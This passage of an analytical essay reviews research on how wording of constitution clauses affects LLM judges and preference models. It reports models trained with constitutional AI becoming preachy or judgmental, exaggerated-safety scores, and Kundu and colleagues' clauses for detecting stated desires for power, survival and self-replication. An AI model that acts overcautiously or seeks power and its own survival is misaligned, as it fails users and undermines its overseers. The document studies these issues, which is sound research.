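The average gain across conversations is probably smaller than the 6 points in the example at 55%. The regression gives each conversation its own baseline, so the odds ratio describes the change within a conversation, and those baselines vary widely. Where the judge would already match people 90% of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.27 only raises the rate to 92%.

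### Framing or subject matter?

The larger problem is that the positive and negative clauses are about different things, because people tend to write prohibitions about some subjects and aspirations about others. Kyrychenko and colleagues compared existing clauses and did not rewrite any from one framing into the other while keeping the subject the same.

Differences in subject could account for the whole framing effect. The paper's statistical grouping of the clauses put many of Anthropic's cautionary clauses, which are mostly negative, into one group and its clauses on ethics, freedoms and rights, which are mostly positive, into another. Compared with random guessing, the odds ratio for a match was 1.39 for the caution group and 1.86 for the rights group. The ratio between the two is 1.34, slightly larger than the framing effect of 1.27, and the framing regression did not adjust for these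 groups.

Some labels also appear to depend more on a clause's subject than on its grammar. The researchers labelled "reflects the values of control or dominance over people and resources" as negative, although it describes a quality to favour and contains no prohibition. A clause like this would probably match people's judgments less often, however it was phrased.

Negative clauses are also at a disadvantage in this test because they often concern a problem that neither response has. Suppose a user asks how to cook pasta and gets two friendly recipes. "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" gives the judge no reason to prefer either, so the judge's verdict will match the human choice about half the time. "Choose the response that is more helpful" nearly always gives the judge something to compare. The three clauses with the lowest match rates, all just above 51%, are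 the ones that discourage building a relationship with the user, giving medical advice and giving financial advice, which are irrelevant to many conversations.

The team's example of framing, "most reliable" versus "least unreliable", is also unusual, and neither wording is among the 185 clauses. "Least unreliable" makes the reader reverse the meaning twice, once for "least" and once for "un-", whereas an ordinary prohibition such as "does not invent facts" requires only one reversal. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not". *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that comparative wording such as "more" and "less" pushed models towards particular errors, even in simple numerical comparisons with a known answer. Difficulty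 with "least unreliable" could therefore come from the prefix or the comparative wording, so it is weak evidence about prohibitions in general.

The three worked examples in the judge's prompt may have added to the difficulty. Their clauses called for more creativity, more talk of climate change and encouragement to go to work. All three named something the answer should do, so none demonstrated choosing the answer with the least of something.

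### A matched-pair test

To isolate the effect of framing, one would write each norm both as something to do and as something to avoid, then give the judge the same answers under both wordings. One pair could be "Choose the response that keeps more of the user's personal information private" and "Choose the response that reveals less of the user's personal information". As in the policy test, annotators should first confirm that the two wordings mean the same thing. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if they don't, different verdicts are not evidence of failure.

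People should also judge each pair of answers by the clause itself, so that the reference labels reflect what the clause asks for rather than a general preference. The difference in accuracy between the two framings then depends only on the pairs where exactly one wording gives the correct verdict. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs of answers, only the positive wording is right in 80 and only the negative wording is right in 50. The positive wording is 3 points more accurate, with a standard error of about 1.1 points (the square root of 130, divided by 1,000). Random variation between reruns adds about equally to both counts, so it makes the estimate less precise without favouring either framing.

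In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) ran a similar test with compliance checks instead of choices between answers. They defined twelve criteria for how a counsellor should behave in a support conversation and wrote each as an affirmative requirement and as a negated sentence with the same meaning. Six inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided whether the counsellor had met or violated each criterion, or whether it did not apply. They judged 60 real support dialogues translated into Korean and 144 short constructed cases.

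When the criteria were in English, the models gave different verdicts to the affirmative and negated versions 12.1% of the time. When two equivalent clauses get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, so the average error rate across both framings must be at least 6%. Judges from different companies also agreed less with each other on negated criteria. On the constructed cases, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges, fell from 0.89 for affirmative criteria to 0.78 for negated ones. Adding one example that satisfied the clause and one that violated it raised kappa for negated criteria to 0.85.

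Some of the 12.1% is rerun noise, which Han and Kim did not subtract. They measured it separately, as kappa across three identical runs. If a judge's verdicts split evenly between "met" and "violated", two runs disagree at a rate of (1 − kappa) ÷ 2, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. The table compares this estimate with each judge's flip rate, which is how often its verdict changed between equivalent English criteria on the constructed cases. The flip rates also include a second kind of pair, in which the same rule appears once with a condition and once with an exception.

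| Judge | Kappa across reruns | Estimated rerun noise | Flips between equivalent criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.97 | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.95 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.94 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 5.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.74 | 13.1% | 9.7% |

By this estimate, the wording clearly affected the two Claude models and had little or no effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The noise figures come from 36 cases and assume an even split, so they are only a guide. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that reasoned before answering, never changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated English versions of the constructed cases, although some verdicts were missing.

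The negated sentences were also harder than most prohibitions, because a negated sentence usually needs two negatives to mean the same as a requirement to do something. One criterion required the counsellor to summarise the conversation at the end, and its negated version was "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Given the Korean version, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but then ruled that this violated the criterion. A single negative, such as "does not share private information", leaves less room for this mistake. Han and Kim collected no human labels, so their test also cannot show which framing is more accurate. Claude drafted all the materials without human review.

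### Is negation itself the problem?

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated negation from other features of a sentence more carefully. They tested models as instruction followers rather than judges, but a program could check every result exactly. They asked eleven models 100 short questions and required answers of N words, where N was 5, 8, 10 or 12. Each model answered each question three times under every wording.

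| Instruction | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

The instructions with two negatives do about as well as the positive one, possibly because they also keep the phrase "exactly N words". If negation were the cause, they should do worst.

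A second experiment with nine of the models supports this reading. The original positive instruction produced the right length 54.9% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the worst "avoid" instruction. Another positive instruction put the number last, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", and produced the right length 36.7% of the time. Moving the target to the end of a positive sentence therefore lowered the success rate by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the 21.1-point drop with the "avoid" wording.

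Which wording worked better also depended on the task. When asked to include a keyword exactly once, six models that the team could compare across tasks succeeded 77.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". When they had to produce JSON, a strict data format, the order reversed, and they succeeded 13.1% of the time with the positive instruction, 16.1% with "do not" and 20.6% with "avoid".

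At least 90% of the annotators' judgments took each wording in the word-count test to require exactly N words, so a drafter can't tell which version will cause trouble by asking colleagues whether it is clear. The size of these effects may not carry over to judges, though, because following a prohibition while writing is harder than recognising a violation in someone else's answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) similarly distinguishes understanding a negative instruction from complying with it.

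### Ignoring "not", or preferring "no"?

Evidence from moral questions seems more alarming. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with statements about an action, such as robbing a store, and measured how often their replies amounted to endorsing it. Open-source models endorsed the action 29% of the time when the statement was that someone should do it, 80% when it was that they should not, and 97% when the negation was more complicated. Commercial models had similar rates under the positive wording, but negation affected them far less.

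The audit attributes this to models attending to "rob the store" and ignoring "NOT", but a general tendency to answer "no" would produce much the same result. A model that endorses the action 29% of the time under the positive wording disagrees with that statement 71% of the time. If it ignored "not", it would disagree with the negated statement at the same rate, and the audit would record 71% endorsement. The observed 80% is close to what either explanation predicts.

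If a judge checks one answer at a time and says "no" too often, the framing of the clause determines whether it is too lenient or too strict. It passes too many answers when asked "Does this response reveal private information?" and fails too many when asked "Does this response protect private information?" This particular bias doesn't arise when the judge chooses between answers (A) and (B), because neither option is "no".

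At least one judge had a strong tendency to answer "not satisfied". When *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed the meaning of medical criteria, most verdicts stayed the same, and nearly all of those were "not satisfied". For answers written by Gemma, the judge rejected both the criterion and its opposite in 82.4% of cases and accepted both in 0.8%. The words "not" and "fail" were also more common in criteria that the judge marked as unsatisfied. This doesn't show that the words caused the verdicts, because a criterion that contains "fail" may describe something answers rarely do. The judge was also a small model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B, so the results may not hold for larger or newer models.

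*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) shows how a judge can respond to a negation and still give the wrong verdict. Most of the models it tested were almost perfectly accurate on positive prompts, but all were significantly less accurate on negated ones. Adding the negation still consistently shifted the probabilities of the two possible answers, though often without changing which was more probable. In those cases, the shift would show up only in labels that record probabilities.

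One remedy is to ask both ways. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) describes the probability of a reply with a simple model:

P = σ((θ ± m) ÷ s)

Here σ is the logistic function, θ can be read as the model's underlying leaning, m is the shift caused by the framing, and s sets how decisive the model is. One framing adds m and the opposite framing subtracts it, so m cancels out if a trainer converts both probabilities to log-odds and averages them.

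Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.73 that an answer is acceptable under a positive clause and 0.45 under the matching negative clause, after the trainer swaps "yes" and "no" for the negative clause. The log-odds are 1.0 and −0.2, and their average of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.60. Averaging doubles the number of calls to the judge, and it cancels the effect of framing only if the two framings shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions.

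### The reversal after fine-tuning

Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained models on clause-based labels and checked which clauses the models followed better. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B and used 11,230 conversations from a harmlessness dataset. They trained one model on labels from all 58 of Anthropic's clauses and another on labels from 15 of those clauses, which they selected with a statistical procedure.

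The trained models and the original then answered 300 further questions from the same dataset. For each of the 58 clauses, Llama-3-8B chose between a trained model's answer and the original's. A win rate of 0.50 means that training made no difference on that clause. These are some of the highest and lowest results:

| What the clause asks for | Framing label | Model trained on 58 clauses | Model trained on 15 clauses |
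|---|---|---|---|
| Least threatening or aggressive | Negative | 0.627 | 0.633 |
| No medical advice or claim to medical authority | Negative | 0.620 | 0.633 |
| Fewest unsupported assumptions about the user | Negative | 0.603 | 0.643 |
| "most harmless, helpful, and honest" | Positive | 0.577 | 0.580 |
| Suitable for children | Positive | 0.550 | 0.560 |
| Least racist, sexist and discriminatory | Negative | 0.347 | 0.330 |
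| "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" | Positive | 0.337 | 0.320 |
| Recognises a right to universal equality | Positive | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| Friendly and socially acceptable | Positive | 0.257 | 0.233 |
| Puts humanity's good before the assistant's interests | Positive | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Ethical awareness without sounding condescending | Negative | 0.233 | 0.210 |

Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that the trained models did better on negatively framed caution clauses (win rates above 0.55) than on positively framed, abstract clauses about ethics and rights (below 0.35). They suggest that models follow clear rules about actions more easily than broad ideals because models can't adapt a principle to its context as people do.

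The exceptions are hard to fit into this account. The lowest win rate and the result for avoiding racism and sexism both belong to clauses labelled negative. In the most striking case, two positive clauses ask for the same three qualities in a different order. "Most harmless, helpful, and honest" had a win rate of 0.577, while "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" had 0.337. The 24-point gap is about six times its standard error for 300 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither framing nor abstractness can explain it, since both clauses have the same labels and nearly the same words. Llama-3-8B may have given more weight to whichever quality came first.

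Another possible explanation is that training made the models more cautious in general. The training conversations and test questions all came from a harmlessness dataset, full of questions that invite harmful replies. Training on such data would plausibly make answers milder and more guarded, so they would win under clauses against aggression or medical advice and lose under clauses that ask for friendliness, regardless of whether each clause says what to do or what to avoid. This would also explain the worst result, because a model that has learned to object to harmful requests can easily sound condescending.

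Results from the model trained on 15 clauses give this view some support. Those 15 included the clauses on universal equality, humanity's good and ethical awareness, and each clause was used for about 750 labels on average, compared with about 190 when all 58 were used. The model's win rates on these three clauses were still slightly lower than those of the model trained on all 58. If the win rate measured how well a model had learned a particular clause, four times as many labels should have raised it.

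The rival explanation, that training simply made the models more timid, doesn't fit one result so well. On a separate test of exaggerated safety, where a lower score is better, the trained models scored 0.42 and 0.39, compared with 0.56 for the original. Greater timidity should have raised these scores, so the shift must have been more specific than a general reluctance to answer, perhaps a change in tone.

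*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) defends negative clauses on theoretical grounds. It argues that constitutional AI works because its clauses mostly describe clear violations that a model can check one at a time, such as whether a response contains instructions for making weapons. But that question is easy to check because it is specific, so the argument supports concrete clauses more than prohibitions. A positive clause such as "gives the number of a crisis line" is just as easy to check, while "avoids being unethical" is negative but vague.

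The two C3AI results are compatible because they measure different things. The regression measures whether a judge using a clause picks the answer that people picked, while the win rate measures whether training improved the answers by the standard of that clause. To test whether framing affects training, one could train two models on the same conversations and clauses, with the clauses worded positively for one model and negatively for the other, and have people compare their answers. Repeating this with helpfulness conversations would show how much of the C3AI reversal came from the harmlessness data.

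## Do judges notice how strongly a clause is worded?

Judges' verdicts change a lot when a rewrite changes how serious a breach must be to count as unsafe, but little or not at all when it mainly softens the verb. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of the small judges' verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. When they softened "must not" to "should avoid", the excess flip rate was between −2.5 and 6.1 percentage points. There is little evidence on emphasis, such as capitals or "above all", and most of it is indirect.

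### Verbs, thresholds and emphasis

A drafter can make a privacy clause stricter by changing the verb, from "should avoid revealing" to "must not reveal". Linguists call verbs such as "should", "must" and "have to" deontic modals, and *The Deontic Gap* (2026) notes that they differ in force and in the authority they invoke. The drafter can also lower the threshold, from "significant private information" to "any private information", so that even a first name might count. Or they can add emphasis by writing "NOT" in capitals or opening with "above all".

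These signals overlap. "Never" is emphatic, but it also rules out exceptions, and "above all" ranks one quality over the others. In a long list, "must" could give one clause priority over another that uses only "should". Capitals come closest to pure emphasis because they leave the words unchanged.

### From a strict policy to a lenient one

Weng and colleagues' strict and lenient policies cover the same six kinds of behaviour. The strict one uses "must not", "any" and "no exceptions", while the lenient one uses "should avoid", "clearly and significantly" and "where reasonable". For example, sharing user data is unsafe under the strict policy "unless the user has explicitly authorized that exact recipient". It is unsafe under the lenient policy only if the agent has "clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient" or the disclosure causes significant harm. If a record contains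 nothing about authorisation and the harm is minor, sharing is therefore unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the lenient one.

The policies also give opposite instructions for doubtful cases. Under the strict policy the default is "unsafe", while under the lenient policy the judge should lean towards "safe". Weng and colleagues describe the difference between the policies as a change of threshold language only, but the verb, the burden of proof and the rule for close calls change too. The test can't show which of these four changes moved the verdicts, though the small effect of softening the verb suggests that it was mostly the other three.

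The table compares the switch, tested on 200 ASSEBench records per judge, with the softened verb and the rewrites that kept the meaning. The last three columns are in percentage points, with rerun noise subtracted. This subtraction is approximate for the switch because it uses the noise from the main test.

| Judge | Verdicts flipped by the switch | Switch, minus noise | Softened verb | Equivalent rewrites |
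|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 54.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 65.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 33.9 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 52.7 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

The switch flipped 516 verdicts across the five judges, and only one went from safe to unsafe. The result held in the later repeat, on ATBench and under the second policy, where the switch flipped between 24% and 71% of the small judges' verdicts, always towards "safe".

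Length or detail may account for part of the effect if the strict policy is the longer one. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges' leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one, although accuracy stayed about the same. This might also help explain why adding irrelevant metadata to the policy pushed verdicts towards "unsafe".

### Did the right verdicts change?

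Weng and colleagues take the one-way flips as evidence that judges track the policy's threshold. Judges clearly respond to the threshold, but the human labels suggest that they do so imprecisely. Of the 200 records, 150 were clear, meaning they had the same human label under ASSEBench's strict and lenient standards, and 50 were ambiguous, meaning their labels differed. A judge that matched the human labels under both standards would flip on only the 50 ambiguous records, a rate of 25%.

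Claude-Haiku-4.5's rate of 32% is close to this, but most of the verdicts it changed were on clear records, where they should have stayed the same. It changed its verdict on 47 of the 150 clear records and 17 of the 50 ambiguous ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict on 102 clear records and 39 ambiguous ones. A judge that changes its verdict on a clear record must contradict the human label under one of the two policies, and this happened on 30% to 68% of the clear records, depending on the judge.

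In some of these flips, the judge may still have followed the policy text correctly. ASSEBench's labellers worked from the benchmark's own standards, which may differ less than the two policies do. A policy that treats every doubtful case as unsafe, for example, could be stricter than any standard the labellers used.

Weng and colleagues say that a judge's response should be proportional to the change in threshold, but their summary score counts only the direction in which verdicts flip. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5% of its verdicts and Claude-Haiku-4.5 changed 32.0%, yet both get full marks on this test.

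### Softening "must not" to "should avoid"

The softened verb had a clear effect on only two of the small judges, Claude-Haiku-4.5 (95% interval 1.5 to 8.6 points) and Gemini-3-Flash (2.6 to 10.4). The intervals for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 included zero. Estimates from the later repeat, ATBench and the second policy ranged from −0.7 to 5.3 points.

Even these figures may overstate the effect of the verb. In the sample rewrite, "must not share" became "should avoid sharing", but "without verified authorization" also became "without reasonable indication of authorization". The second change lowers the standard of evidence, so the rewrite changed the clause's threshold as well as its verb.

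It is arguably reasonable for the judge's labels to change little when the verb is softened. Under the original policy, the judge should answer "unsafe" if the agent does any of the listed things. A softer verb makes the rule sound less binding, but sharing private data is still on the list. Adding a phrase such as "clear and significant" changes which actions belong on the list.

The excess flip rate can also miss a consistent shift towards leniency. Suppose a judge calls one record unsafe with a probability of 0.8 and another with a probability of 0.2, and softening the verb lowers both by 0.1. Rerun noise is 0.32 for each record, so the excess is

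leaning unsafe: (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) − 0.32 = +0.06

leaning safe: (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) − 0.32 = −0.06

The average is zero even though the judge has become more lenient on both records. Changes can cancel out like this only on records where the judge's verdict is uncertain, and most verdicts were stable across reruns. Counting the flips in each direction would help reveal the cancellation.

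For each judge, switching the threshold changed at least three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive rewrite that kept the policy's meaning. Weng and colleagues' claim that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength" therefore does not hold for the threshold, but it is roughly right for the verb. Softening the verb and rewriting the policy without changing its meaning had effects within about 2 points of each other for every judge except DeepSeek-V3.2, which responded less to the softer verb than to the rewrites.

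### Recognising an obligation without grading it

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found a similar effect in single sentences. They asked models whether everyday sentences such as "I play with the boy's cars" expressed an obligation. The six models in the main comparison said yes at most 4% of the time when the sentence had no modal verb, and between 54% and 98% of the time when it had one. The choice of verb mattered much less, with averages of 86% for "must", 83% for "ought to", 79% for "should" and 64% for "have to".

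These models, which included GPT-4o and several small open models, mostly treated modal verbs as a sign of an obligation and were not very sensitive to how strong it was. Some were much more sensitive to a threshold in the question. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without a modal verb. Other models still answered yes more often when the sentence contained a modal verb.

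The models could recognise an obligation, but the verb also had little effect when they had to apply a norm. Park and colleagues wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevents a person from meeting a commitment, such as a family emergency on the day of a volunteer shift. Adding "must" made little difference to whether the models judged that the person still had to comply. This task is closer to a judge's work than labelling sentences is, but the scenarios didn't involve judging answers against a constitution.

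In principle, the verb matters even less when a judge chooses between two answers, because one has to win whether the clause says answers "must" or "should" reveal less private information. The threshold a clause sets can still matter. If answer A mentions a colleague's first name and answer B mentions no one, a ban on "any private information" favours B. A ban on "significant private information" may allow both, and the judge might then prefer A because it is more useful. Such pairs are probably a minority, so the 32% to 71% from the policy test shouldn't be read as a forecast for preference labels.

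### Harsh tone and harsh rules

Tone is easier to separate from content in exam marking. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. They measured how far each model's marks were, on average, from the mean of two human graders' marks on a 35-point scale. The two humans differed by 2.61 points on average.

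When 17 open models graded student work with a neutral prompt, their average errors ranged from 2.85 to 7.49 points. Researchers then added a short preamble that began "You are a HARSH teaching assistant." It included an instruction to give flawed work the "MINIMUM defensible score" and ended "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Average error rose to at least 8 points for 14 of the 17 models, and three of them gave almost every student zero.

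The adjective had little effect on the error. Swapping it between "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" and "FAIR" while keeping the other two sentences changed the error by 0.94 to 2.15 points across five models, in no consistent direction. One model that stopped grading under the harsh preamble was still off by about 25 points when the preamble called it a "FAIR" assistant.

Habibullah and colleagues also tested the sentences separately on three models. The opening line alone changed each model's error by less than 2 points. Adding only the ban on partial credit made two models give nearly everyone zero. The instruction to award the minimum score was also harmful, and for one model it was worse than the ban.

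This resembles the policy results, because wording that changed which work earned marks mattered far more than wording that set the tone. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "never", because the ban also contradicts the marking scheme, which awards partial credit, and the team did not test a softer version such as "avoid giving partial credit". In two runs that they checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zero scores came with a written explanation that listed partial credit, so the score followed the ban while the explanation followed the marking scheme.

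The harsh preamble affected closed models less. It made GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and two Gemini models less accurate by 0.9 to 2.4 points, and none stopped grading. On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble made seven of the 17 open models more accurate because they had been marking too generously. A drafter therefore needs to know whether a judge already marks too generously or too harshly before making a clause stricter.

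Fine-tuning on about 3,900 human-marked examples largely removed the problem. In five small open models, the harsh preambles then changed the error by at most 0.32 points. This is a good result for exam marking but less clearly good for a judge that applies a constitution, because a judge trained to give the same verdicts whatever the instructions might also ignore a deliberate change to a clause.

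### Capitals and "above all"

No published experiment appears to have varied capitals or phrases such as "above all" in constitution clauses while keeping everything else the same. The nearest evidence on capitals is *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), which changed the case of the correct answer inside test questions and reading passages. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, capitals raised the attention on the answer, meaning the weight the model gives it when processing the rest of the text, by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.85 points when the answer was in capitals and everything else was in lower case.

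Accuracy rose by up to 8.95 points in other models that answer without reasoning first, but typically changed by less than half a point in models that reason before answering. It is therefore plausible that "NOT" in capitals helps a judge that answers without reasoning to notice a prohibition, and has little effect on a reasoning judge. But accuracy reliably rose only when Dillitzer and colleagues put the correct answer in capitals, which gives the model a useful hint, and it fell when they made the answer less prominent than the surrounding text. Capitals in a clause don't give a judge this hint, because they emphasize part of the instructions rather than the correct verdict.

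Anthropic's 2023 list contains a clause with several of these signals. It asks for the most harmless and ethical response, puts "NOT" in capitals when it rules out toxic, racist or sexist answers, and begins its final sentence with "Above all". Anthropic says the clause worked remarkably well and credits its breadth. The company published no comparison with a version without the emphasis, so the emphasis may have had no effect.

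### Clauses that made a model judgmental

Anthropic also found early on that models trained with constitutional AI sometimes became "judgmental or annoying". It responded by adding clauses that asked for a more proportionate reaction, and gave three examples:

- One asks for "more ethical and moral awareness without sounding excessively condescending, reactive, obnoxious, or condemnatory".
- Another asks for the less harmful response, but adds "try to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive".
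- A third asks for a response that is harmless, helpful and polite "without sounding overly-reactive or accusatory".

All three clauses still ask for ethical or harmless answers but limit their tone with threshold words such as "excessively", "too" and "overly". This gives the judge a reason to reject a harmless but preachy response, which a softer verb would not do. Anthropic presents the episode as a sign that developers can correct a model's behaviour by writing a new clause. The post includes no measurements from before and after the change, and it doesn't establish that strong wording caused the problem. Many clauses that reward the more ethical response could produce a preachy model even if each were mildly worded.

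The random draw also limits the effect of tempering clauses. Three of the 58 clauses on the 2023 list would decide only about 5% of comparisons if each clause had an equal chance of selection. In Kyrychenko and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on all 58 clauses did worst on the one about ethical awareness without condescension.

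## Can one general principle replace a list of specific ones?

A capable judge given a principle such as "do what's best for humanity" can label answers almost as well as it does with specific clauses, if the unwanted behaviour is obviously connected to humanity's good. Specific clauses do better when the drafter wants something that doesn't follow from the principle. The best evidence comes from Kundu and colleagues, who had the same judge label the same pairs of answers under both kinds of constitution.

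### Twenty specific clauses and nine general ones

The specific constitution had four clauses for each of five traits. Three of the traits are stated desires (to gain power, to survive and to copy oneself), and the other two are risk-seeking and insistence on having one's own identity. Most of the clauses are plain, such as "Which of these responses indicates less of a desire for self-replication?" One identity clause is more demanding and calls for the response that is "most consistent with Parfit's views on identity". The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity matters less than people think.

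For each comparison, the judge saw one of nine phrasings of the general constitution, drawn at random, and never the summary "Do what's best for humanity". With one phrasing, it had to choose the response that "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer, and with another, the response that is "less existentially risky for the human race".

Three of the nine phrasings are narrower than the summary suggests. They concern whether the AI puts humanity's good before its own interests or has any desires besides the good of humanity. An AI that says it wants power or survival for itself fails these almost by definition, so about a third of the "general" labels came from clauses that nearly name the traits. Kundu and colleagues say they chose the wording "somewhat arbitrarily" and did not try to optimise it, so it is unclear how well the other six phrasings would have done alone.

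The team trained three preference models on the resulting labels, each with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

| Preference model | Training questions | Clauses used for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trait model | 98,777 about the five traits | 20 specific, four per trait |
| Special humanity model | The same questions, with the same answers | Nine general |
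| General humanity model | 97,706 about a wider range of traits | Nine general |

The trait model and the special humanity model give the cleanest comparison because only their clauses differ. The general humanity model also had different questions, which the team produced by having a language model propose further worrying traits and write questions about each.

### What the general clauses caught and missed

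Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions on traits close to the original five. A typical question is whether the AI would make a given statement, such as one about shaping the political and economic world to serve one's own goals. The preference model is right if it scores the harmless answer higher than the risky one. Guessing would be right about half the time.

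The trait model did slightly better on average than the humanity models, which were nearly as good on several traits. The humanity models did worst on self-identity, where they preferred the harmless answer just under 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues present this as a sign that the general clauses work even there. With 1,000 questions, the result is clearly above chance, but it is much closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

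They suggest that self-identity is only weakly connected to what is good for humanity, which seems right. An AI that calls itself an individual doesn't obviously hurt anyone, so a judge who applies the general principle faithfully has little reason to mark the answer down. The developers prefer AI systems that don't insist on an identity, but a judge can't be expected to derive that from concern for humanity, so a drafter who wants that result has to write the preference into the constitution.

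The general clauses did better on ordinary harmfulness. The team tested the models on 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one, and on another 438 pairs that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Both humanity models beat the trait model on both sets. The special humanity model differed from the trait model only in its clauses, so its advantage must come from them. The general humanity model also detected harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

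A likely reason is that a specific clause makes the judge ignore everything outside its subject. Suppose answer A is polite but says the assistant would like to copy itself, while answer B insults the user but expresses no such wish. Under the self-replication clause the judge should prefer B, whereas a clause about humanity's good lets it take the insult into account. The results for different model sizes fit this explanation, because larger trait models were better at recognising the traits but worse at recognising ordinary harm.

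However, the trait model also recognised traits beyond the five its clauses covered. It had reasonable success on all 14 further traits tested, including narcissism, psychopathy and a desire for wealth. The humanity models also did well on most of these but struggled with neuroticism, which again has no clear connection to humanity's good.

### The cost of matching clauses to questions

The specific clauses had an advantage in this experiment that they wouldn't have in every constitution. Kundu and colleagues knew which trait each question was about, so they always paired a question about power, for example, with one of the four clauses about power. If they had drawn clauses at random from all 20, only 20% of the questions would get a clause on the right trait.

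A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when a specific clause fits the question and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Under a general clause it is right 75% of the time on every question. If m is the share of questions that get a fitting clause, the accuracy with specific clauses is

0.90 × m + 0.50 × (1 − m)

If every question gets a specific clause that fits, accuracy is 90%, well above the general clause's 75%. If the clauses are drawn at random, the share of questions that get a fitting clause, m, is 0.20 and accuracy falls to 58%. The two approaches are equally accurate when m = (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.625, so the specific clauses are better only if more than five in eight questions get a clause that fits.

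The assumption that a judge guesses when a clause is irrelevant fits the C3AI results for clauses about medical and financial advice. It probably underestimates how useful the trait clauses are, because they overlap. An answer that shows less desire for power will often show less interest in self-preservation too. Still, a drafter who adds narrow clauses to a list from which clauses are drawn at random should expect each one to be irrelevant to many of the questions it is paired with, while a general clause applies to almost all of them.

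### Why only the largest model learned the general principle

Kundu and colleagues also trained preference models with 6.4, 13, 22 and 52 billion parameters on the same labels. On average across the nine trait tests, the humanity models appeared effective only at 175 billion parameters. Model size mattered somewhat less with labels from the specific clauses. The 52-billion model trained on those labels did reasonably well on the desire for survival, the desire for power and risk-seeking, but lagged on the other traits.

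The judge had 175 billion parameters throughout and only the preference model changed size, so this result doesn't show that small judges can't apply a general clause. The smaller preference models failed to work out the pattern behind the labels, which they had to do without seeing a clause. That is plausibly harder when the labels reflect a broad idea of humanity's good than when they all reward the same visible feature, such as showing no wish for more power. The smaller models trained on the humanity labels did learn to recognise ordinary harm fairly well, so they had trouble with the subtler traits in particular.

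The threshold also applies to Anthropic's models from 2023. Newer models can do much more with the same number of parameters, so a drafter shouldn't treat 175 billion as a minimum today.

The size of the model that wrote the answers had the opposite effect. Trait models consistently did better when trained on answers from a 6.4-billion-parameter assistant than on answers from assistants with 22 or 175 billion. The team tentatively suggests that pairs of answers from a smaller model differ more in meaning, while two answers from a large model may differ only in phrasing. If both answers show the same desire for power, even the best clause about power can't produce a useful label.

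### From labels to an assistant

Kundu and colleagues went on to train three assistants by reinforcement learning. All three started from the same partly trained helpful model and practised on the same questions for 500 steps. They differed in the reward:

- The humanity-only assistant learned from the general humanity model, with no human labels in the reward.
- The mixed assistant's reward combined the same 97,706 humanity comparisons with an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness.
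- The standard assistant's reward combined those helpfulness comparisons with 97,706 harmlessness comparisons, which the judge made using the original sixteen clauses of constitutional AI.

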